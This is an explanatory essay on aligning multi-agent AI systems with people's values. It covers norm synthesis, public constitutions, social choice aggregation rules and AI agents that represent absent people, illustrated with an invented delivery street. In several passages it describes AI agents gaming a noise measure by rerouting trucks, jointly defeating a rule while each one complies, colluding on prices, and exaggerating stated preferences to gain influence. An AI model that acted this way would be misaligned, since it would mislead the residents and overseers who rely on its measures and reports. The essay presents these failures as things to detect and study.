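In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) estimate this by averaging over many simulated paths. They explain that their approach departs from the original account in two ways. It evaluates where the system ends up instead of each step, and it uses the view of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, instead of combining the views of individuals. They consider the second change more significant. On the invented street, an examiner at city hall might rate the district's average noise as excellent even though fifty people can't sleep.

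The other change makes less difference than one might expect. If a preference between two states is just the difference between their scores, the preferences along a path add up to the difference between the first and last scores. Eleven noisy months followed by a quiet one can then score as well as twelve quiet months under either formula. Montes and Sierra mention scoring every state along the path instead and taking the average or the minimum, which suits sleep better. Another solution is to include a running count of noisy nights in each state's description, so that the final state includes the total.

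### A tax system for 200 simulated agents

Montes and Sierra apply their formula to an invented society of 200 agents, each starting with random wealth between 0 and 100. At each step, the agents pay taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. Four norms set the tax rates for five wealth groups, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine.

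The example has two values, equality and fairness. The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini index, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 (equal) to 1. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, and its score is twice the share of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus 1. A search program tried many combinations of tax rates, shares, catch rates and fines. It simulated 500 paths of ten steps for each combination and kept improving the best ones.

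| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes or fines) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| A combined score, close to the product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Whichever of the two was lower | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that were best for equality were bad for fairness, but the norms that were best for fairness were still reasonably good for equality. Because the conflict between two values can be stronger in one direction than the other, designers should score every candidate norm on all the values people have named, including those it wasn't meant to serve.

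Montes and Sierra also measured how much each norm contributed, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference a norm makes when it is added to every combination of the others. The tax rates accounted for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality. Each of the other three norms contributed more than twice as much to fairness as the tax rates did. The same method could show residents which clause of an agreement keeps the street quiet and which only delays parcels. But a clause that helps in some combinations and harms in others can average out to zero, so residents should test the agreement without a clause before dropping it.

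The simulated agents made no decisions, since evaders always evaded and the others always paid. The firms' agents, by contrast, would look for the most profitable way to obey a new rule. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extends the approach to agents that differ from one another and to up to five values, but its tests are also toy tax scenarios. These studies show that designers can search for norms systematically, but not that the resulting norms would work for real agents.

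### Three places to put a value

Designers can put a value into each agent's objective, the rules for how agents interact, or written principles that the agents have to interpret.

An objective is the quantity an agent tries to increase. In the delivery example, Firm A's agent could subtract the residents' losses from Firm A's gains. The agent would then value the night route at 6 − 15 = −9 thousand euros a month and the depot at 3 − 1 = 2 thousand. Both agents must consent to a shared route, so one agent with this objective could block it, but it couldn't stop Firm B from sending its own trucks.

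Objectives are also easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose both agents subtract the residents' full loss when they evaluate a plan, and one plan means a gain of 6 for each firm and a loss of 8 for the residents. The plan makes the three parties 4 better off in total, but each agent values it at 6 − 8 = −2 and rejects it, because both agents count the whole loss and neither counts the other firm's gain. Having each agent subtract half the loss would fix this.

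Montes and Sierra point out a more basic difficulty: building values into agents requires complete access to their inner workings. Whoever runs a shared platform doesn't have that access if other people built the agents. The city, for example, can't easily check what Firm B's agent is really trying to increase.

Rules of interaction avoid this problem because they apply to every agent, whoever built it. They also deal with harm that no single agent causes. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) argues that individually aligned agents can produce collectively unsafe outcomes when they share finite resources, such as computing power or public databases. Quiet on a street is a similarly finite resource. The paper is a position paper, not an experiment, but it fits the earlier finding that outside enforcement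 reduced collusion between pricing agents while a ban in their instructions did not. However, somebody needs authority over all the agents, and the rules cover only the actions they name.

Written principles can cover cases nobody thought of. "Do not disturb people's sleep for a small saving" applies to delivery robots as well as trucks. But the agent has to decide what counts as small, and two firms' agents may decide differently. *C3AI* (2025) summarises research by Kundu and colleagues, who found that training assistants on a few general principles about the good of humanity made them relatively harmless, while specific principles were better at steering finer details of behaviour.

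For the invented street, the night ban belongs in the booking system, because it is precise and has to bind both firms. Written principles are more useful for unforeseen cases, and an objective that includes the burden on residents can help an agent choose among the routes the rules allow. If only one of these is possible, the booking-system rule seems best, because residents can check it without knowing anything about the agents.

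### Letting the public write the principles

Most experiments with publicly written principles concern chatbots. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train the model on the results. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes a model's values easier to understand and debate than training on the ratings of paid workers, whose individual choices are opaque.

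Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write such a list. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 US adults took part, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. They used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote on existing rules or add their own. The researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles.

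Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on this public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. As far as they knew, the public model was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports relatively low polarisation, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public model's performance as equal to or better than the standard model's.

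This suggests that public input need not make a model worse, but it is weaker evidence that the public got what it asked for. When *C3AI* appeared, nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution. Rewriting participants' statements by hand can also change their meaning, so participants should see the final wording next to what they originally wrote.

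*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. On the invented street, the 250 residents round the corner could again outvote the fifty. A national sample will include hardly anyone from a particular street, so a national constitution can supply general principles but not a limit on trucks.

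Later exercises have given the public a narrower role. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views OpenAI compared with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. In earlier pilot studies, OpenAI had asked around 1,000 people to review model behaviour and proposed rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework and lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. On Arnstein's ladder, these exercises are consultation, since OpenAI decides which disagreements lead to changes.

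Anthropic (2026) surveyed far more people, nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, about their hopes and fears for AI. Job losses were the most common fear (64%), followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%). Surveying more people doesn't give them more control if they have less to decide. These answers could help a company decide what to work on, but they are about as far from a rule as "nights should be quiet".

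### How the rules fail, and how to notice

A measure can rise without any improvement in the value it stands for. In the tax example, the norms that were best for equality distributed wealth very evenly, but most of the evaders became the richest agents in the society. The norms that were best for fairness pushed the evaders into the poorest group, partly by letting very little money flow into or out of it. Since there are only ten evaders, at least 30 of the group's 40 members were law-abiding agents stuck there with them. These norms still scored 0.93 for fairness because the formula counts only evaders.

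The same thing could happen on the street if the microphone hangs at the front and the agents learn to send trucks down the back lane. A warning sign would be that the score improves but complaints don't fall. To catch this, residents can keep a second measure, such as notes on what woke them, that the engineers never use to choose rules. If the two measures diverge, the engineers should look for a better measure before they adjust the rule.

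Agents can also defeat a rule's purpose together even when each one obeys it. For example, a rule meant to limit noise might tell every agent to send its truck down whichever street is quietest. If ten agents find the same street quietest at midnight, they will all send their trucks there, making it noisy even though each agent complied. Only testing all the agents together would reveal this problem before deployment. Once the agents are in operation, the sign of it is that they all comply while the outcome the rule was meant to improve gets worse. A better rule would limit the total number of trucks on each street and require agents to reserve a place before sending one.

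Values can also change after deployment. Nurses who work nights may move into the street and need quiet by day, or more residents may come to depend on early deliveries of medicine. Tzeng and Dignum argue that systems should adapt to such changes, but also that people make short-term compromises without giving up their values. Their example is an employee who values transparency but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks for it. Similarly, a resident who accepts a night delivery during a snowstorm still cares about sleep. An agent that relaxed the ban on night deliveries after every such exception would soon remove it entirely.

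Residents should review the measure itself and have the engineers rerun the simulations when they see warning signs, such as a steady rise in requests for exceptions or complaints about something that nobody measures. Rules in a booking system are easier to update than principles used in training, because changes to those principles take effect only after someone retrains the model.

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values. The paper predicts that any equilibrium will be temporary, because members come and go and their values change, and it proposes restoring equilibrium by refining the norms and influencing members' values. Influencing values is risky when one side has more power. The firms could reach an equilibrium by persuading residents that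 they don't really mind the trucks, which is close to the course on sleeping through noise, on the second rung of Arnstein's ladder. Fewer complaints would therefore be a good sign only if the nights had also become quieter.

### Are values just preferences?

Sierra and colleagues define values as preferences over states of the world. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls a broader family of such views preferentist. On these views, an AI system acting for one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and a system acting for several people should satisfy their combined preferences.

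This approach has much in its favor. It lets residents judge their own lives without having to agree on why quiet matters. It also gives engineers something they can ask about and calculate with. A value may be more than a ranking, but an agent that has to choose between two routes needs some way to rank them.

One objection is that preferences, like instructions and intentions, can be misinformed, irrational or unethical (*The Challenge of Value Alignment*, 2021). A resident might accept 60 euros a month for the night route because nobody told her how many trucks would come. Preferentists can reply that the system should satisfy the preferences she would have if she knew. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes these ideal preferences from revealed preferences, which people show through their choices. But somebody then has to judge what she would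 want, which makes the approach much less simple.

Revealed preferences have problems of their own. An order for a parcel at seven in the morning is poor evidence of what kind of street a resident wants to live on, because one order makes almost no difference to the number of trucks. Yet if many residents place such orders, the firms could claim that they prefer night trucks. People may also have preferences that shouldn't count, such as a wish to send the trucks through a poorer street. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists antisocial preferences among the difficulties that supporters of the approach acknowledge, along with preferences that change and the problem of combining different people's preferences.

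The formula also assumes that people can trade values against each other. Sierra and colleagues accept that their approach eventually requires putting values on a common scale. The parent of a child with asthma may reject any such trade. Some protections also matter apart from their effects on outcomes. Residents may want the right to hear about a new route in advance even if this never changes a route, but a simulation that scores only noise and deliveries would give that right no value. Earlier work by Serramià and colleagues avoids this problem by specifying directly which values each norm supports. Montes and Sierra object that it does so without further justification. That criticism is fair for a norm meant to reduce noise, but less so for a right to information.

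Gabriel instead proposes looking for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* similarly calls for principles that are widely endorsed by the people whose lives the technology affects. Endorsing a principle may itself be a preference about rules, as a preferentist could argue, but it can differ from the same person's preference about outcomes. For example, someone who would vote for her own 4 euros might still reject the principle that her neighbours should lose sleep to provide it.

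Preferences seem most useful for choosing among rules that are already acceptable. The residents could first exclude any rule that leaves a child's bedroom above 45 decibels at night, then use the scores to compare the rest.

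## Settling disagreements among the people affected

Once the unacceptable rules have been removed, somebody still has to combine the scores of people who disagree about the rest. A method for combining them is called an aggregation rule, and the study of such methods is called social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to the 18th-century work of Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda.

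Suppose three groups on the invented street disagree about vans at night: the residents, the people who load and drive the vans, and the shopkeepers, who want their stock before they open. If they can't agree, the city will close the street to all delivery vans, which every group considers worse than any of the options. Each group scores each option by how much better it is than the closure.

| Invented option | Residents | Night workers | Shopkeepers |
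|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on night vans | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Cap on night vans | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| No limit | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Here are six aggregation rules applied to these scores. The Borda count gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place.

| Aggregation rule | Ban | Cap | No limit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per group | 1 | 0 | 2 | No limit |
| Borda count | 2 | 3 | 4 | No limit |
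| Sum of the scores | 13 | 13 | 16 | No limit |
| Score of the worst-off group | 1 | 4 | 1 | Cap |
| Product of the scores | 27 | 80 | 56 | Cap |
| At least 3 for every group | Fails | Passes | Fails | Cap |

Three of the rules let the vans run all night and three limit them, even though the scores are the same. A city that picks the rule after seeing the scores is in effect picking the result. It should commit to a rule beforehand and explain its choice, although anyone who can guess the scores can also predict what each rule would decide.

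### What each rule assumes

Giving each group one vote avoids comparing people's gains, because only each group's favourite option counts. If the ban is replaced with no limit, the residents lose 8 points and the shopkeepers gain 4, but the vote treats these as equal. The residents would object to that, and they might also object to the grouping, since they would lose by three to one if drivers and loaders each had a vote. The Borda count, which the food charity's algorithm also used, takes account of second choices but not of how much anyone cares.

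The sum does count the size of each gain, so it must assume that a point means the same to everyone. If the residents had used a scale with twice as many points, the totals would be 22 for the ban, 18 for the cap and 17 for no limit, and the ban would win. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) describes the same problem in systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour. A person's rewards fit their behaviour equally well when all of them are multiplied by ten, so a sum of rewards across people depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

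One option is to put everyone's preferences on the same scale before combining them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this for the weights that people attach to different features of an outcome, then averages the weights, and notes that using the average amounts to maximising the sum of people's utilities. In the street example, setting each group's best option at 1 and its worst at 0 gives totals of 2 for no limit, about 1.2 for the cap and 1 for the ban. But scaling this way assumes that every group has the same amount at stake, which supporters of stake-weighted votes deny. The residents also complain that an option can have the highest total however low it scores for one group, if others gain enough.

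To apply the worst-off rule, someone must instead be able to tell that the residents' 1 is a worse position than the shopkeepers' 3. The night workers and shopkeepers would object that, in moving from no limit to the cap, they would lose 7 points between them while the residents would gain only 4. The rule would also rank an option that gives every group 1.1 above one that gives them 1, 8 and 7, which seems hard to defend.

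The product is Nash's bargaining rule with three parties, so changing one group's scale does not change the order of the options. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) presents it as a rule built around agreement, in contrast to the sum. As in the firms' bargain with the residents, the result depends on the fallback. If the city left the street without limits when talks failed, the ban and the cap would each make some group worse off than no agreement, so the street would stay without limits. If the fallback were the ban, the ban would stay. The residents would object to the first fallback and the night workers to the second.

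*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats the sum, the worst-off rule and the product as members of one family. For three groups with scores *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, the usual formula is:

W = [(*v*₁^α + *v*₂^α + *v*₃^α) / 3]^(1/α)

When α = 1, this is the average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As α approaches 0, the ranking becomes that of the product, and as α falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. In the invented case, the winning option changes from "no limit" to "the cap" when α drops below about 0.29.

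Most people won't have a view about α, but they can answer a question like the one in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026): is it better for everyone to get 2, or for half the people to get 3 and the other half 1? The two options are equal if judged by the sum of what people get, but 2 for everyone is better if judged by the product.

A minimum guarantee removes options instead of ranking them. A minimum of 1 leaves every option, any minimum above 1 and up to 4 leaves only the cap, and a minimum of 5 leaves none.

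Another compromise, which the table leaves out, is to alternate between a month with the ban and a month without limits. The groups would then average 5, 4.5 and 5, so two would do better than under the cap and none would do worse. This is a real improvement only if a quiet month makes up for a month of bad sleep. Anyone who doubts this can require the minimum of 3 to hold every month, which rules out alternating because the residents get 1 whenever there is no limit.

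### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Theory does not identify one correct rule for settling disagreements. Condorcet found an early obstacle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates with three voters who rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers a different one.

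Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
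- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Most practical methods break the fourth condition. For example, somebody could propose two extra versions of the street's cap, identical except for more paperwork, and every group could rank them just below the original. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points. The original cap would then get 9 points and no limit would get 8, so the cap would win the Borda count because of two proposals that nobody wanted. An AI agent can write hundreds of near-identical proposals, so a city that uses such a rule would need to merge duplicates and control who may add options.

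Sensible voting methods also disagree with one another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known methods each produce a different winner. C wins the Borda count. A wins an instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks a majority cycle at its narrowest result.

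Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, have concluded from Arrow's theorem that the will of the people is an illusion. That goes too far. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options. Majority cycles also can't arise if the options lie on a line, say from strict to lenient, and everyone likes options less the further they are from a favourite. (The three invented groups have preferences of this kind, and no limit beats both other options by two to one.)

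The theorem also applies only to rankings. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Anyone who disagrees can use the sum or the worst-off rule, but must then defend the comparisons between people that these rules require. Relying on the theorem also involves value judgments, since Arrow described his conditions as such.

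In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a companion result about voting methods that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options could win and no one person dictates the result, then in some situations somebody can do better by misreporting her ranking. Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't remove the problem, because people can exaggerate their scores just as they can exaggerate their stakes.

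The theorem doesn't imply that misreporting will be common or easy. People often know too little about how others will vote to misreport effectively, but Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this ignorance as a safeguard. AI agents that can simulate thousands of ballots would presumably make it even less reliable.

When a group has to settle on a single number, using the median gives some protection against exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a chatbot's answer deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. The street could set its cap the same way. If the residents want 2 vans a night, the shopkeepers 8 and the night workers 12, the median is 8, and the residents gain nothing by asking for 0. However, the median doesn't reflect how badly each group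 is affected, so the cap would still be 8 if each van made the residents lose three times as much sleep.

### Aggregation in the training of AI systems

Developers of language models have long used an aggregation rule, though they rarely discuss it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a program fits a score to each answer so that the gaps between scores predict people's choices, and the developer trains the model to give high-scoring answers. Halpern and colleagues show that, with complete data and a separate score for every answer, these scores rank the answers as a Borda count would. The method therefore tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

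Real systems use one formula to score all answers. With a simple type of formula, the fitted scores can rank one answer above another that everybody prefers. The comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If people split evenly between two routes, the data look the same whether nobody cares or one route would keep half the residents awake. Under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one would be enough to tell these cases apart, which is an easy improvement for anyone surveying residents.

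Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose a rule for combining people's conflicting judgments, rather than treat disagreement as noise around one correct answer. In one version of their proposal, a jury ranks the possible answers, and an explicit rule combines the rankings before training. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the rule combines the predicted ratings for a representative population. They expect the result to be fairer, more accurate and more widely supported. This is plausible, but the paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test it. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree. This may suit chatbots, but when two groups share a street, the same vans affect both.

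*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument beyond training. It proposes collective control at each stage of a system's development, beginning with whether to build it for a given use. Affected people could set conditions for approval, such as a maximum level of bias in a system that filters job applications. They would choose what to measure through a vote designed to represent different groups, and the median of their preferred values would set each threshold. Bachmann and colleagues know of no existing method that does both at once. Later decisions concern the training data, the labels, the type of model, the values it should follow and the information it uses when running. At some of these stages people might only rule out unacceptable options, because developers can too easily dismiss public views on technical matters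 as unworkable.

The more practical proposal is to turn the conditions of social choice theory into tests. Treating everyone equally is too weak a condition, since a system that ignores everybody meets it. A better test is to run the system on the same cases with and without a group's stated preferences, and count how often stating them leaves the group worse off. Engineers could do this with the firms' agents over a thousand simulated nights. The proposal is conceptual, though, and leaves open who the affected people are and how those without technical knowledge should form their views. Under it, the developer does not vote but ultimately decides what the system does, and the tests would not force a delivery firm to act on a bad result.

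### A redistribution rule that won votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI system invent a rule for people to vote on. Groups of four played an online investment game for money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule divided it among them.

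Using about 4,000 records from pilot games, the researchers trained simulated players to imitate people's contributions and had these players vote according to how much they received relative to their starting coins. A learning program then searched for the redistribution rule that won the most simulated votes. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again.

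| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Learned from simulated self-interested players | Mostly to the poorer players, where there were any | 57.2% of 736 |
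| Human referees with about an hour's training | By their own judgement | 62.4% of 244 |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Where starting wealth was most unequal, it got 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, so it had no reliable lead there. Nobody could gain by voting against their own preference, because the votes only set the odds that a rule would be played again. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance.

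Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI". They argue that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and deliberation, in which people may change their minds, and that finding the most popular policy leaves these out. They object similarly to the food charity's algorithm in *WeBuildAI*. The dispute is partly about the word, and Koster and colleagues say they are offering a research method, not a form of government by AI.

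The more serious objection is that a rule preferred by 66% of players may still treat the other third unfairly. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest building protections for minorities into what the program maximises. They consider the danger less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged ones.

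The minority in the game also had some protection because it could stop contributing. When wealth was unequal, the rule that was learned from self-interested players neglected the rich player, who soon stopped contributing. That left less for everyone, including the poorer majority. People asleep beside a road have no contribution to withhold, so a program that maximised the votes of shopkeepers and night workers could neglect them without a similar loss. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related uses of machine learning to design auctions and tax policies, where designers must also decide who counts in the objective.

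### When to vote, when to talk first, and what to keep off the ballot

Aggregating people's preferences straight away makes sense when they know the options, understand how each would affect them and can easily reverse the decision. Most decisions that delivery agents make in a day are of this kind, and there are too many for people to discuss each one. Bachmann and colleagues likewise think complex collective procedures are usually infeasible while a system is running, so people have to agree on principles in advance.

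Talking first is worth the time when the scores are based on beliefs that may be wrong, or when the list of options is poor. In the invented example, the night workers give the ban a 1 because they expect to lose their shifts. Suppose that in a meeting the firms offer them early-morning work at the depot for the same pay, and they raise the score to 5. The ban then has the largest sum (17) and the largest product (135), and it meets the minimum of 3. The offer changes the result under two of the rules without anyone deciding which rule is right.

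Deliberation can also go wrong when confident speakers dominate or a group hides its disagreements to get a joint statement. An article in Communications of the ACM criticises an AI system that drafts statements for people to agree on, arguing that friction and emotional responses help participants understand one another's values. If scores shift after a meeting that produced no new facts, arguments or options, pressure is a likely explanation. Discussion won't resolve some conflicts, so the group should agree beforehand on when to stop and vote.

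Some interests should be protected by rights that no vote can override. The cap gives the residents 4 points but takes 7 from the other two groups, so a minimum guarantee needs a better defence than its effect on the total. The natural defence is that being able to sleep is so basic that it shouldn't depend on how many shopkeepers would profit from the noise. The night workers can similarly claim a right to enough notice before a firm changes their shifts.

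It's better to state such rights in decibels and days of notice than in points. If the guarantee is 3 points, the night workers can claim that the cap is worth only 2 to them, and then no option passes. The list of rights should also be short, because each addition makes it more likely that no option satisfies them all. The groups need to know what happens if none does. On the invented street, the city closes the road, which discourages bluffing, but a group that could accept the closure would have a veto.

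A majority shouldn't set the minimums alone, because the night workers and shopkeepers could vote for a minimum of 1 and keep the vans running all night. Requiring every group's consent would prevent this, as would a law or court that the majority on the street doesn't control.

Even with these protections, one group can lose every vote on the issues they don't cover. Bachmann and colleagues draw on research into fairness over time, which compares a group's influence across a series of decisions with its share of the people affected, using suitable weights. If the residents are a third of those affected and have lost all of the last forty votes, the city should change the voting rule, even if each result looked acceptable.

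## Using AI agents to speak for people who are absent

A fair voting rule only helps people whose views are counted. On the invented street, the night workers are asleep during the meetings, some residents can't read the leaflet, and the firms' agents make far more new agreements every day than anyone could follow. One proposal is to give each of these people an agent representative, an AI agent that speaks for a particular person or group in a discussion or negotiation.

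*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes representation as making an absent person's preferences present through a proxy. It considers a proxy good if it brings about the outcome the person would have brought about. This test is clear, but it is weak in a large group. If the street votes 250 to 50 for the night route, replacing one resident's agent with a coin toss doesn't change the result, so the coin toss passes the test. Someone also has to compare what the agent says with what the resident would say.

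### From the interview to the finished policy

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested representatives of this kind on questions of AI policy. The team, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, used a procedure that a street could copy:

1. An agent interviews the person. It asks how they would divide a budget among four priorities, then asks two follow-up questions, one at a time.
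2. Several agents discuss the budget, each speaking for a different person. Each sends one message per round under an alias, so nobody gains from status or from talking more often.
3. After the first round, a separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget.
4. The agents argue for changes, and the Policy Writer revises the draft after each round.
5. The people see the result and rate the process.

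Outside an experiment, the last step should go beyond a rating by letting the person see what the agent said in her name and correct it before anyone relies on it.

The agents' instructions forbid them to claim that someone holds a view she didn't express, or to accept or reject a proposal on her behalf. The agents may say what she would probably accept. For example, a night worker's agent could say that she would probably support the depot if the early shift pays the same, but it couldn't agree to the depot for her.

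### What gives an agent influence

In the first trial, agents representing simulated people held 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents and reached agreement at the earliest point the procedure allowed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but they also found it in 69% of policies from other groups. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action, so many of the representatives may have been giving a standard answer.

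Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one the person wanted:

Similarity = 100 − (sum of the differences, ignoring signs) / 2

Suppose the delivery firms pay into a street fund. A resident wants 40% for soundproof windows, 30% for trees, 20% for a playground and 10% for lighting, but the group settles on 25% for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity score of 80, which is high even though an equal split takes no account of anyone's wishes. A neighbour who wants everything spent on windows would score 25 from the same split. A similarity score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score the person would get from a group in which nobody spoke for her.

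In the main experiment, the researchers ran 5,947 simulated deliberations and randomly varied six features of the agents. Agents had more influence if they spoke later in the round, or if the person told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact percentages. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no difference.

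A follow-up with 6,000 deliberations used only Google's Gemini models, found the same pattern and gives a sense of the sizes:

| Change to the agent | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | +0.34 |
| Speaking one place later in the round | +0.44 |
| Stating the person's exact percentages | +2.45 |
| Exaggerating the person's percentages | +2.12 |
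| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |

These effects look small, and so does the effect of having a representative at all. The average similarity was 75.0 in a person's own group and 68.8 in other groups, a difference of 6.2 points. If the effects add together, an agent told to write 100 words and be as uncooperative as possible would gain about 6.5 points over one told to write 5 words and be as cooperative as possible, so knowing what to type would help a person about as much as having an agent in the discussion.

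On the street, the shopkeeper who uses AI at work would learn this before the pensioner upstairs. The organisers can give every agent the same model and message length and rotate the speaking order. They can't as easily stop people from telling their agents not to compromise, and some people have good reason to be stubborn. Exaggeration did no better than honest percentages in the follow-up and did worse in the main experiment, so honest people were not at a disadvantage.

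By contrast, Anthropic found that people in its office marketplace who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices. The results may differ because a seller who asks too much loses the sale, whereas the Policy Writer has to turn whatever it receives into a draft. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### How satisfied people were with their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 US adults, after publishing their hypotheses. Each person completed three processes in random order, on randomly chosen topics. In "direct discussion", the participant typed messages in a group with four AI agents playing invented people. In the second process, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy by itself, using that interview and four mock ones.

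Participants compared the three on a scale from 1 to 10, giving direct discussion an average of 7.6, the agent representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They also filled in questionnaires on satisfaction and on the fairness of each procedure. The study reports that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. Each percentage is the representative's improvement over the single AI divided by direct discussion's improvement over it. For satisfaction, these improvements were 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations.

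The share depends heavily on the question:

| What participants rated | Representative above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three processes | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction while the process was running | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

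The 82% comes from unrounded figures. None of these percentages measures how much of a person's view the agent conveyed. The strongest result for representatives is on fairness, because their rating did not differ significantly from that of direct discussion.

But participants in direct discussion talked only with AI agents. The study therefore compares being represented by an agent in a group of AI agents with typing one's own messages to such a group, which some people found hard to keep up with. Asked whether they would prefer a representative or a discussion with other people, participants split evenly, though none had tried the latter in the study. They also came from an online survey platform, and their budgets presumably didn't affect their own lives. People with a personal stake, such as a resident who can't sleep, may be harder to satisfy.

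Satisfaction is also weak evidence that an agent represented someone's views accurately. Participants mostly agreed that their agents had done so, but the employees in Anthropic's market were just as content with the weaker model's deals as with the stronger model's. Of the 28 employees who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's deals.

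Participants' judgements of how accurately the agent spoke for them explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between representation and direct discussion. One participant complained of having no agency, and another wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People may value speaking for themselves, even if someone else would have said much the same.

### An AI mediator between people who are present

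An older system, the Habermas Machine, provides better evidence about discussion among real people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 participants. People write their own opinions on a political question rather than having an AI speak for them. One model then drafts possible group statements, and another predicts which ones the participants will endorse. The participants rank the statements and criticise the top one, and the system revises it.

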